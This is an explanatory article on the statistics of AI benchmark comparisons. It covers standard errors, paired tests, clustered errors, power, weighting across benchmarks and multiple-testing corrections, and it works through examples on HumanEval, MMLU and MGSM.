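# Small gains on many AI benchmarks: when they amount to statistical evidence

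## What a benchmark score estimates and how noisy it is

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. HumanEval has 164 small Python programming problems, and a model scores a point for each program that passes the tests. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school arithmetic word problems. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on subjects ranging from virology to law, and SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix 500 reported bugs from real software projects. The headline score is nearly always the percentage of items the model gets right. Researchers usually present new models and training methods with a table of these percentages, often showing a lead of one to three points on each of several benchmarks. A lead of that size may come from a better model or from luck, and mostly old, fairly simple statistics can help tell which.

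### What the score stands for

People use HumanEval to judge whether a model can program, so its 164 problems stand in for all the similar problems that someone might have written instead. To make this calculable, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The quantity of interest is the model's average score over that population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, calls the population the "question universe". Another 164 equally good problems from it would have given a slightly different score.

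*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of questions like them. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error bars because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* on the work points out.

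The assumption that benchmark questions are drawn at random is usually false. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling at all. In 12.3% of cases the makers used whatever data was readily available, and in another 27.0% they did so for some of the questions. The paper gives the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a score on them would not predict performance on messier arithmetic. Error bars don't cover that kind of mismatch. The calculations below measure only the uncertainty from random sampling, so they give a lower limit on the real uncertainty.

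### The standard error of one score

Score a question 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it does not, and let p be the share of the whole population that the model would get right. The variance of one randomly chosen question is the average squared distance from p. That distance is 1−p with probability p, and p with probability 1−p, so the average square comes to p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p). Variances of independent questions add up, so the number right out of n questions has variance np(1−p). Dividing the count by n to get a score divides the variance by n², and the square root brings the result back to the scale of the score:

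standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the score. For a model with 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 questions, it is √(0.25/164), or 3.9 percentage points. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so the usual 95% confidence interval here is 50% plus or minus 7.7 points. The standard error is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks toward 0% and 100%. At 90%, it is 2.3 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

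That derivation assumes the questions are independent. If ten questions are variants of one template, a model that fails one will probably fail the rest, so the ten give little more information than one. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each grade-school problem. Scores on samples of 100 problems had a spread of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The effect is smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which takes its 500 tasks from just 12 code repositories, because the repository explains only about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results. Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two repositories are about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random.

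### Two models on the same questions

A single score means little without another to set beside it, so the number that matters is the standard error of a difference. If models A and B answered separate sets of questions, their chance errors would be unrelated and the variances would add:

unpaired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For two similar models, the unpaired formula gives a standard error for the difference in scores that is about 1.41 times the standard error of either score. But models nearly always answer the same questions, and the unpaired formula ignores this overlap. Suppose A gets 78% of 500 questions right and B gets 76%, as follows.

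| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 350 | 40 | 390 |
| A wrong | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| Total | 380 | 120 | 500 |

A paired comparison works question by question. A minus B is +1 on 40 questions, −1 on 30, and zero on the other 430, whatever their difficulty. The average is 10/500, the same 2-point lead as before. The average square is 70/500, or 0.14, and subtracting the square of the mean (0.0004) leaves a variance of 0.1396. So the paired standard error is √(0.1396/500), or 1.7 points, against 2.7 points from the unpaired formula. In general, if f is the flip rate (the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right) and d is the difference in scores:

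paired standard error = √((f − d²)/n)

For small gaps d² hardly matters, and the flip rate determines nearly everything.

Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of frontier models on popular benchmarks. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that the common habit of checking whether two models' separate error bars overlap does not settle whether one is better. Separate error bars don't show how often the models disagree.

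### P-values, thresholds and power

If A and B were equally good, each of their 70 disagreements would be a coin toss. Seventy tosses split at least as unevenly as 40 to 30, in one direction or the other, about 28% of the time. That figure is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no true difference. With enough questions, the normal curve gives nearly the same answer. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score (here 2/1.67, or 1.2), for which the normal curve gives a p-value of 23%. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 5%, which corresponds to a z-score of 1.96.

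The same 2-point lead can pass or fail this test. If the models had disagreed on only 18 questions, with A ahead 14 to 4, the scores could still have been 78% and 76%, but the p-value would have been 3%. A reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell which case applies.

A 5% threshold lets through one false alarm in every twenty comparisons between equal models, so anyone who runs many tests has to correct for their number. The opposite mistake is to miss a difference that exists. Power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach that, the true gap has to exceed the 1.96 line by a further 0.84 standard errors, for a total of 2.8. Miller rearranges this into a formula for the number of questions:

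n = 2.8² × v / δ²

Here δ is the gap to be detected and v is the variance of the question-by-question difference (0.1396 in the example above). With a v of 1/9, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. This value of v is based on the assumption that the models' answers have no randomness, which is optimistic for most current benchmarks.

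### Two sources of noise

Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same model may get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. This is prediction noise. Data noise is the chance error from having these questions and not others of the same kind. Let u be the probability that a model answers a particular question correctly. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single graded answer in two:

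total variance = variance of u across questions + average of u(1−u)

The first term is data noise and the second is prediction noise. They add up to p(1−p), so the standard error derived earlier already includes both if the model answers each question once.

Averaging repeated answers to each question shrinks only the second term. In Miller's worked case, where u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the data part is 1/12 and the prediction part 1/6. Averaging two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, can reduce prediction noise without extra answers. Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn prediction noise into data noise, which averaging repeated answers doesn't remove. *Measuring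 all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found this shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, with about the same total.

Which noise to count depends on the claim. For a driving-theory test with a published question list, or for a handful of famous open problems, the particular questions are the whole point and only prediction noise matters. A claim about ability in general has to include data noise as well. Wang's illustration is a pair of models that never vary their answers. One gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. Rerunning them would give the same scores forever, and yet the standard deviation of such a count is 5, so the lead means nothing about the next hundred questions. An error bar made by rerunning a model on one benchmark misses this entirely. Wang finds that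 mistake in the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. (Neither noise includes training noise, the differences between models trained by the same recipe with another random seed.)

### A rule of thumb for the noise

The paired standard error needs question-level results, which most announcements leave out. Wang looked for a way to estimate it without them, by computing it for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models on many benchmarks. The values turned out to be quite predictable. On most benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is close to the standard error of one model alone:

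SE(A−B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1−p)/n)

The rule implies a flip rate of roughly p(1−p), where p is the models' accuracy, so two similar models would disagree on about 25% of the questions at 50% accuracy and 9% at 90%. For the two-by-two table above, the rule gives 1.9 points, and the true figure was 1.7. The rule also implies a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' question scores, which is the middle of Anthropic's range of 0.3 to 0.7. At either end of that range, the rule would be off by about 20%.

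Wang attributes the pattern to how question difficulty is distributed. Models of a given level get most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, with fewer in between. If u follows a distribution of that shape (a beta distribution with parameters p and 1−p) and the two models answer independently with the same u, the variance of their difference averages exactly p(1−p). Models disagree more than this rule predicts when they score near chance on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. Wang's data cover only right-or-wrong scoring, and the analysis does not correct for related questions.

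Wang also found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. It was about a sixth of the prediction part for two training runs from the same starting checkpoint, tested on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging over many answers per question can therefore make comparisons much more precise, especially between closely related models. Wang's HumanEval figures, for models near 50% accuracy, show the size of this gain.

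| Design on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The models and the 164 problems are the same in every row. Most published comparisons give only the information in the top row. Wang notes that Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gave unpaired intervals of around 7 points either way, so two models' scores must be about 10 points apart to differ clearly, and that many of the gaps in the report are smaller.

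### How large a gap each benchmark can detect

Wang's rule gives an estimate of any benchmark's resolution from its size. The table below applies it to two models near 50% accuracy and two near 90%, with a paired comparison and one answer per question. The "significant" columns give the smallest observed gap that reaches p < 0.05 (1.96 standard errors). The "reliable" columns give the minimum detectable difference, which is the true gap that such a test would detect 80% of the time (2.8 standard errors). All gaps are in percentage points.

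| Benchmark | Questions | Significant, at 50% | Significant, at 90% | Reliable, at 50% | Reliable, at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 17.9 | 10.7 | 25.6 | 15.3 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 10.9 | 6.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
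| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

At 50% accuracy, a 2-point lead is 281 questions and nearly five standard errors on MMLU, but only three questions and half a standard error on HumanEval. The MMLU lead is therefore very unlikely to be sampling noise. If the true gap on HumanEval were 2 points, a single paired test would detect it only about 8% of the time. A gap on HumanEval must reach 7.7 points to count as significant, so any significant result would overstate that true gap almost fourfold or more.

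Results from real model pairs agree well with these estimates. *Eval-Arena*, an earlier project by Wang and others, ran thousands of match-ups and recorded the smallest gap that was significant and the largest that was not. On HumanEval these were 4.9 and 9.8 points, and gaps in between could be significant or not, depending on the flip rate. On GSM8K they were 1.5 and 2.6 points. On MMLU, gaps became significant between 0.8 and 0.9 points. For SWE-bench Verified, the companion site to Wang's paper, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), lists a paired standard error of 1.9 points, so a gap there must be about 3.7 points to be significant.

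The AIME row understates the uncertainty. The normal curve is a poor approximation with 30 questions, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* against using it with fewer than a few hundred. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers all 30 AIME questions correctly, or all of them incorrectly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's ability were known exactly. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend as one replacement, runs from 89% to 100% for a perfect score.

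Paired comparisons on small benchmarks can still be tested by treating each question that only one model gets right as a coin toss. If all of these questions favor the same model, the p-value is 6% with five of them and 3% with six. An exact test at the 5% level therefore needs at least six, as *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes for its own sets of 60 tasks, where six tasks amount to 10 points. On AIME, which has 30 problems, six amount to 20 points, and they are enough only if the better model also solves every problem the other one solved. A model that already solves 27 of the 30 leaves only three to gain, so no successor can beat it significantly in a single run. Sampling more answers per question reduces the prediction noise, but not the noise from the choice of 30 problems.

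Even large benchmarks can't always separate the top models, because their scores are close. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked the nine pairs of adjacent models in the MMLU-Pro top ten and found that four fell short of the usual standard of 5% significance and 80% power. Accounting for the clustering of questions by subject raised that number to six.

### Significant is not the same as important

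With enough data, any difference becomes statistically significant. Wang imagines model A with a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 true-or-false questions and model B with a 61% chance. Enough repeated answers would establish beyond doubt that B is better. With only one answer per question, the difference has a standard error of 7 points, so a 1-point gap is too small to detect. If each model may answer many times and submit its most common answer, both score 100%. Users can't tell from a p-value which of these results they should care about, because that requires a separate judgement about how large a gap would matter.

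The reverse error, treating a non-significant gap as evidence that two models are equal, is probably more common with small benchmarks. A 5-point lead on HumanEval at 50% accuracy is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −3 to +13 points, which includes differences that any programmer would notice. The test is too small to determine whether the models differ. Reporting the gap with its interval avoids both mistakes.

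The improvement from doubling a model's size is a rough yardstick for an important gap. *Eval-Arena* reports that the median gain from doubling was 13 times the noise on MMLU and 7 times on GSM8K, but only 1.1 times on HumanEval. A single comparison on HumanEval would therefore usually miss even the effect of doubling a model's size, and most refinements that papers propose surely have a smaller effect.

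### How often researchers check

As far as anyone has counted, papers that introduce benchmarks rarely use statistics to compare results. Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts read the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark for language models. Only 16.0% of those papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The count leaves out the far more numerous papers that only report scores on benchmarks, as well as benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. There is no obvious reason to expect either group to use statistics more often.

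In September 2026, Arawjo still cited the 16% figure as the state of the field. Official advice has started to change. A July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), recommends a power analysis when choosing a benchmark but does not cover how to interpret results.

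## Two models compared on MATH, HumanEval and MGSM

Miller opens the 2024 paper by comparing two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, for a job that mostly involves coding and mathematics. Both take three real benchmarks: MATH (5,000 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (the 164 Python problems) and MGSM (2,500 grade-school word problems in ten languages). Neither model scores higher on all three, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each benchmark. Miller made up the scores, but much current practice follows the paper's way of analyzing them. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that applies Miller's formulas to question-level results, on the view that the field already had the statistics but lacked standard software.

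| Benchmark | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon minus Dreadnought | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | 0.7 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | 2.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | 1.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

The standard errors are for paired comparisons, and the one for MGSM allows for related questions. (The paper's first table gives Dreadnought 87.7% on HumanEval, a misprint for 86.7%. The HumanEval standard error of 2.1 may be wrong too, since the paper's own formula gives 2.6 with the inputs it prints. The calculations below use 2.1, and 2.6 would not change their conclusions.)

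### What two wins out of three are worth

Dreadnought leads on two of the three benchmarks, by slightly wider margins than Galleon's lead on the third. But with three benchmarks and no ties, one model always wins at least two, even if the models are equally good. Counting wins also gives a lead of five problems on HumanEval the same weight as a lead of 125 problems on MATH.

Dreadnought's five-problem lead on HumanEval is weak evidence. The standard error of 2.1 points implies that the models disagreed on only about a dozen problems, so Dreadnought must have won them by something like 8 to 3 or 9 to 4. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The normal approximation gives a p-value of only 14%, and this kind of error is why Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it on benchmarks this small. The MGSM lead has a p-value of 11%.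 Galleon's lead on MATH is 3.6 standard errors, and equally good models would show a gap that large in fewer than one in 2,000 comparisons.

Only the MATH result is significant, but this doesn't justify leaning toward Galleon, which Miller suggests a careful analyst would do. The intervals for HumanEval and MGSM include Dreadnought leads more than twice as large as Galleon's lead on MATH. A precision-weighted average of these two benchmarks (the method is explained below) puts Dreadnought 2.9 points ahead, with a standard error of 1.3 and a p-value of 3%. This p-value is too low because it comes from grouping two results after seeing that they agree, but it is still a good reason not to treat both leads as zero.

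### Ten translations of 250 problems

The 2,500 questions in MGSM are really 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that can't work out a problem in German will often fail on it in Thai as well. Each problem is therefore a cluster, a group of questions whose results tend to go together. Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error:

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

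SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s̄ is the model's average score, and sᵢ and sⱼ are its scores on two different questions from the same cluster. The sum includes every such pair, counted in both orders. The products are mostly positive when the model tends to get both questions right or both wrong, which raises the standard error, and they roughly cancel out when results within a cluster are unrelated. If a model always got all ten versions of a problem right or all ten wrong, its standard error would be √10 (about 3.2) times the ordinary one, as if MGSM had only 250 questions.

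Miller measured the effect on Anthropic models. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. The last column below shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio, which is how many unrelated questions would be equally informative.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
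| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but is worth nearly three times as many unrelated ones. An approximation from survey sampling, which *GYROval* (2026) cites in presenting a benchmark of cultural values, helps explain this. Clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of questions per cluster and ρ is the correlation between two questions in the same cluster. Working backward from Miller's figures, ρ is roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. DROP has about 16 questions per passage as well as the strongest correlation, so its standard error triples. (*evalci* attributes the threefold increase to repeated answers to the same question, but in Miller's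 data it comes from different questions about the same passage.)

For a comparison of two models, the same formula applies to the difference between their scores on each question. Without it, the standard error of the MGSM difference would be about 1.0 instead of 1.7, and Dreadnought's lead of 2.7 points would appear significant, with a p-value below 1%, only because the analysis counted every problem ten times.

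The correction needs enough clusters to work. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum and notes that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8–12%. MGSM and DROP are well above the minimum, but SWE-bench Verified, with 12 code repositories, is below it. Clustering by problem also treats MGSM's ten languages as fixed, but for a claim about languages in general, they are a small sample. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), a study of multilingual evaluation, resamples languages for this reason and suggests that treating the benchmark as fixed may understate the uncertainty.

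### Two averages with opposite signs

The overall difference between the two models is a weighted average, Σwd, where d is the difference on each benchmark and the weights w add up to 1. The three benchmarks have separate questions, so the standard error of that average is √(Σw²SE²), where SE is the standard error of each difference.

With equal weights, the average difference is (2.5 − 3.1 − 2.7)/3, or −1.1 points, with a standard error of √(0.7² + 2.1² + 1.7²)/3, or 0.9. Dreadnought is ahead, but not significantly (p = 0.24). This average is noisier than MATH alone, which had a standard error of 0.7. Wang similarly warns that averaging MMLU and HumanEval directly is likely to give a worse result than using MMLU alone.

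Medical researchers face this problem when they combine clinical trials of different sizes. They usually weight each result by its precision, 1/SE². These weights minimize the uncertainty of the average, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for medical reviewers. Here the weights are 2.04 for MATH, 0.23 for HumanEval and 0.35 for MGSM, so MATH gets 78% of the total. The weighted average is +1.3 points, with a standard error of 1/√2.61, or 0.6. Galleon's lead is significant (p = 0.03).

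| Weighting | MATH | HumanEval | MGSM | Average difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| Each question equal | 65% | 2% | 33% | +0.7 | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| By precision | 78% | 9% | 13% | +1.3 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

Every row is calculated correctly, but the rows measure different things. An equal-weight average gives the expected gain for someone who cares equally about Python, competition mathematics and multilingual arithmetic. Weighting every question equally gives the expected gain on a question drawn at random from all 7,664, which few people want to know. Wang notes that this weighting has the most statistical power when all the questions are of one kind, but is harder to justify when benchmarks test different abilities.

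Precision weighting answers the narrower question of how large Galleon's true gain is if it is the same on every benchmark. Under that assumption, all three benchmarks measure the same quantity, so it makes sense to give the most weight to the least noisy one. If the true gains differ, the weighted average depends on how many questions each benchmark happens to have. Suppose the observed differences equaled the true ones and HumanEval had 5,000 problems instead of 164. The precision-weighted average would move from +1.3 to −1.9 points, although neither model had changed.

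Precision weighting can be defended even when the true effects differ. Domínguez Islas and Rice (2018), in *Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta‐analysis*, show that it targets the weighted average that the data can estimate most precisely, though they grant that this average may be an incomplete summary if the effects vary too much. The defense seems weaker for benchmarks than for clinical trials, because a large benchmark doesn't represent more of a user's work in the way that a large trial represents more patients.

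Someone choosing between the models could instead set the weights by how they expect to use them. A team that plans to spend half its time on coding might give HumanEval a weight of 50% and MATH and MGSM 25% each. Dreadnought would then lead by 1.6 points with a standard error of 1.1, which is not significant either.

### Testing for a common gain

Whether the three differences could share one true value is itself testable. The usual statistic, Q, takes each benchmark's distance from the precision-weighted average, squares it, divides by the squared standard error and adds up the results:

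Q = Σ (d − 1.3)²/SE² = 2.8 + 4.4 + 5.6 ≈ 12.9

The calculation uses the unrounded average, 1.33. If the true gain were the same on all three benchmarks, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of benchmarks, and would average 2. A value of 12.9 or more would occur about 0.2% of the time. I² estimates the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences rather than chance. Here it equals (Q − 2)/Q, or 84%.

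So the three benchmarks have no common gain for the pooled +1.3 to estimate, even though it is statistically significant. Deeks and colleagues warn that in this situation the pooled effect may not exist in any population, and that its confidence interval is then meaningless as well as too narrow. The Q test rejects equal gains here despite the low power it has with few studies. Domínguez Islas and Rice point out this low power, which means a non-significant Q would not have shown that the gains were equal.

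The three differences are still inconsistent with one another when converted to odds ratios, with a Q of 10.6 and a p-value of 0.5%. Measuring in percentage points can make a constant improvement in odds look uneven, because multiplying the odds of success by the same factor adds more points at 63% than at 87%, but it can't change the sign of a difference.

Random-effects models are the standard way to average results that differ. They treat the three true gains as draws from a wider population of possible gains and estimate that population's average. The simplest version, the DerSimonian–Laird method, first uses Q to estimate how much the true gains vary, then adds that variance to each benchmark's own. For Galleon and Dreadnought, the estimated spread is 3.4 points, which is large enough to make the weights nearly equal despite the benchmarks' different precision. The average is −0.8 with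 a standard error of 2.1. The ordinary 95% interval runs from −5.0 to +3.4, and a common correction for small numbers of studies widens it to −8.8 to +7.2. Deeks and colleagues say that with only three studies the ordinary interval is likely to be too narrow and the corrected one too wide. With either interval, three benchmarks provide almost no information about a fourth, and nobody drew these three at random from a population of benchmarks.

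Real evaluations have the same problem. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) examined how worked examples in a prompt change accuracy on science problems, and combined the results across tasks with the same random-effects method. In economics, accuracy fell by 12.8 points on average, with an I² of 91%. In chemistry, the average fall of 5.3 points was not statistically significant, but I² was 95%. The examples affected different chemistry tasks in opposite directions, and the average hid most of that variation.

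The three separate differences between Galleon and Dreadnought are therefore more useful than any average. The sharpest contrast is between MATH and MGSM, although both test mathematics. If the models were real, the next step would be to break the MGSM scores down by language, since Dreadnought might be better at languages rather than at arithmetic.

### Power on HumanEval

Suppose Galleon's true gain on HumanEval were 2 points, the kind of improvement that papers often report. Observed gaps would scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of 2.1. To be significant, a gap must reach 1.96 × 2.1, or 4.1 points, which is about one standard deviation above the true gain. The power, or chance of a significant result, is therefore about 16%, and any significant gain would be at least twice the true one. The table shows the same calculation for all three benchmarks, assuming a true gain of 2 points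 on each.

| Benchmark | Smallest significant gap | Power | Average significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.4 | 82% | 2.2 |
| MGSM | 3.3 | 22% | 4.3 |
| HumanEval | 4.1 | 16% | 5.2 |

At the same flip rate, HumanEval would need about 1,400 problems to reach 80% power. Averaging several answers per question can also help. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

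In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommended that researchers calculate the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of a significant result divided by the true effect. The ratio is 1.12 at 80% power but rises quickly once power falls below 50%, and in this example it is 2.6 on HumanEval. Their own example is a survey in which the share of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents than among other parents, with a p-value of 1.5%. Known influences on the sex ratio mostly change that share by about a percentage point or less. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from that survey would on average be about eight times the true difference, and it would have the wrong sign about a fifth of the time.

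The assumed true effect has to come from outside the data, since a result that was noticed for being significant is already inflated. The calculation's practical usefulness is disputed. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, reports with some surprise that Gelman now sees its value as mainly rhetorical and would not use it in practice. But the twofold bound for HumanEval depends only on the threshold and an assumed gain of 2 points. A smaller assumed gain would imply more exaggeration.

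Language researchers were warned about this well before Miller's paper. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the minimum detectable difference for the tests in GLUE, then a popular set of language-understanding benchmarks. On SST-2, which has 1,821 test sentences to classify as positive or negative, a new model needed a true gain of about 1.0 point over the best existing model for 80% power. Papers claiming a record had reported average gains of 0.6 points, often over weaker baselines. On MRPC, a paraphrase test with 1,725 items, the required gain was 1.6 points and the average reported gain was 0.6. Card and colleagues suggested that the field consider no longer using either test to compare models. They estimated that only 46% of the improvements they collected from GLUE papers came from comparisons with adequate power.

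Card and colleagues also checked the accuracy of such predictions using 143 submissions to the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test. Based on results on a separate validation set, they estimated that 19 submissions had improved enough on the previous best for at least 80% power, and 14 of those 19 (74%) were significantly better on the test set. Their analysis treats each test separately, and in a footnote they leave the power of claims about improvement on several tasks at once for future work.

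## Ranking nine models on MMLU and six on MMLU-Pro

Comparing Galleon with Dreadnought took one test per benchmark. A leaderboard of K models takes K(K − 1)/2 tests, one for each pair, which is 15 for six models and 36 for nine. Each pair of equally good models adds another chance of mistaking noise for a difference.

### How false positives accumulate

If two models are equally good, a test at the 5% level avoids a false alarm 95% of the time. With k independent tests of this kind, the probability of avoiding one every time is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The probability of at least one false positive is therefore

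1 − 0.95^k

This is the family-wise error rate, where "family" means the set of tests considered together. It is 26% for six independent tests, 54% for 15 and 84% for 36. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) retells a story from the statistician John Tukey's lectures, in which a young psychologist is pleased to find 11 significant results among 250 tests, and a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

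Tests between pairs of models are not independent, because the pairs share models. If model A gets a lucky set of questions, it will look better than B, C and D at once. Four equal models produce 0.3 false positives per leaderboard on average (six tests at 5% each), but the false positives tend to occur together, so more leaderboards have none than if the tests were independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extended Miller's example to four equally good models on 400 shared questions and simulated it 2,000 times. Uncorrected tests gave at least one false positive in 19.2% of the runs, compared with 4.2% after a Bonferroni correction (explained below).

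A calculation with the normal curve gives the same answer for four models and also works for larger leaderboards. The last column assumes that every model's score is equally noisy and that every pair of scores is equally correlated.

| Equally good models | Pairs | Family-wise error if tests were independent | Actual family-wise error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 26% | 20% |
| 6 | 15 | 54% | 37% |
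| 9 | 36 | 84% | 57% |

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose a paper compares a new model with an old one on six benchmarks and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.027, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.300. Without a correction, five of the six results are significant. The three usual corrections, Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg, leave one, two and four significant results, respectively.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Only the p-value of 0.004 meets this threshold. The probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the six separate probabilities, which is 5%, however the tests are correlated.

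Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never stricter. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, then 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.004 and 0.009 pass, but 0.027 fails against 0.0125, and so do all larger p-values. To see why the thresholds can safely rise, suppose the models are really equal on three of the six benchmarks. At most three real differences can pass before the first false positive, so at least three tests remain at that point and the threshold is no higher than 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three equal benchmarks produces a p-value that low is at most three times 0.05/3, or 5%.

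The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold proportional to its rank, here 0.05 × 1/6, 0.05 × 2/6 and so on. Working down from the largest p-value, it finds the first that meets its threshold, then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. In the example, 0.300 and 0.045 fail but 0.030 passes, so 0.027 passes too, although it misses its own threshold.

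| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Results that pass** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

With the cutoff set at the 0.030 result, six tests would produce at most 6 × 0.030, or 0.18, false positives on average. Four results fall at or below that cutoff, so the estimated share of false positives among them is 0.18/4, or 4.5%. At 0.045, the same calculation gives 5.4%, which is too high.

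Bonferroni and Holm suit cases where a single wrong claim would do damage, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a long list of results of which a few may be wrong. If no real differences exist, every significant result is false, so the two error rates are equal. Holm's guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other, whereas the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for a common kind of positive dependence.

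### Nine models on MMLU

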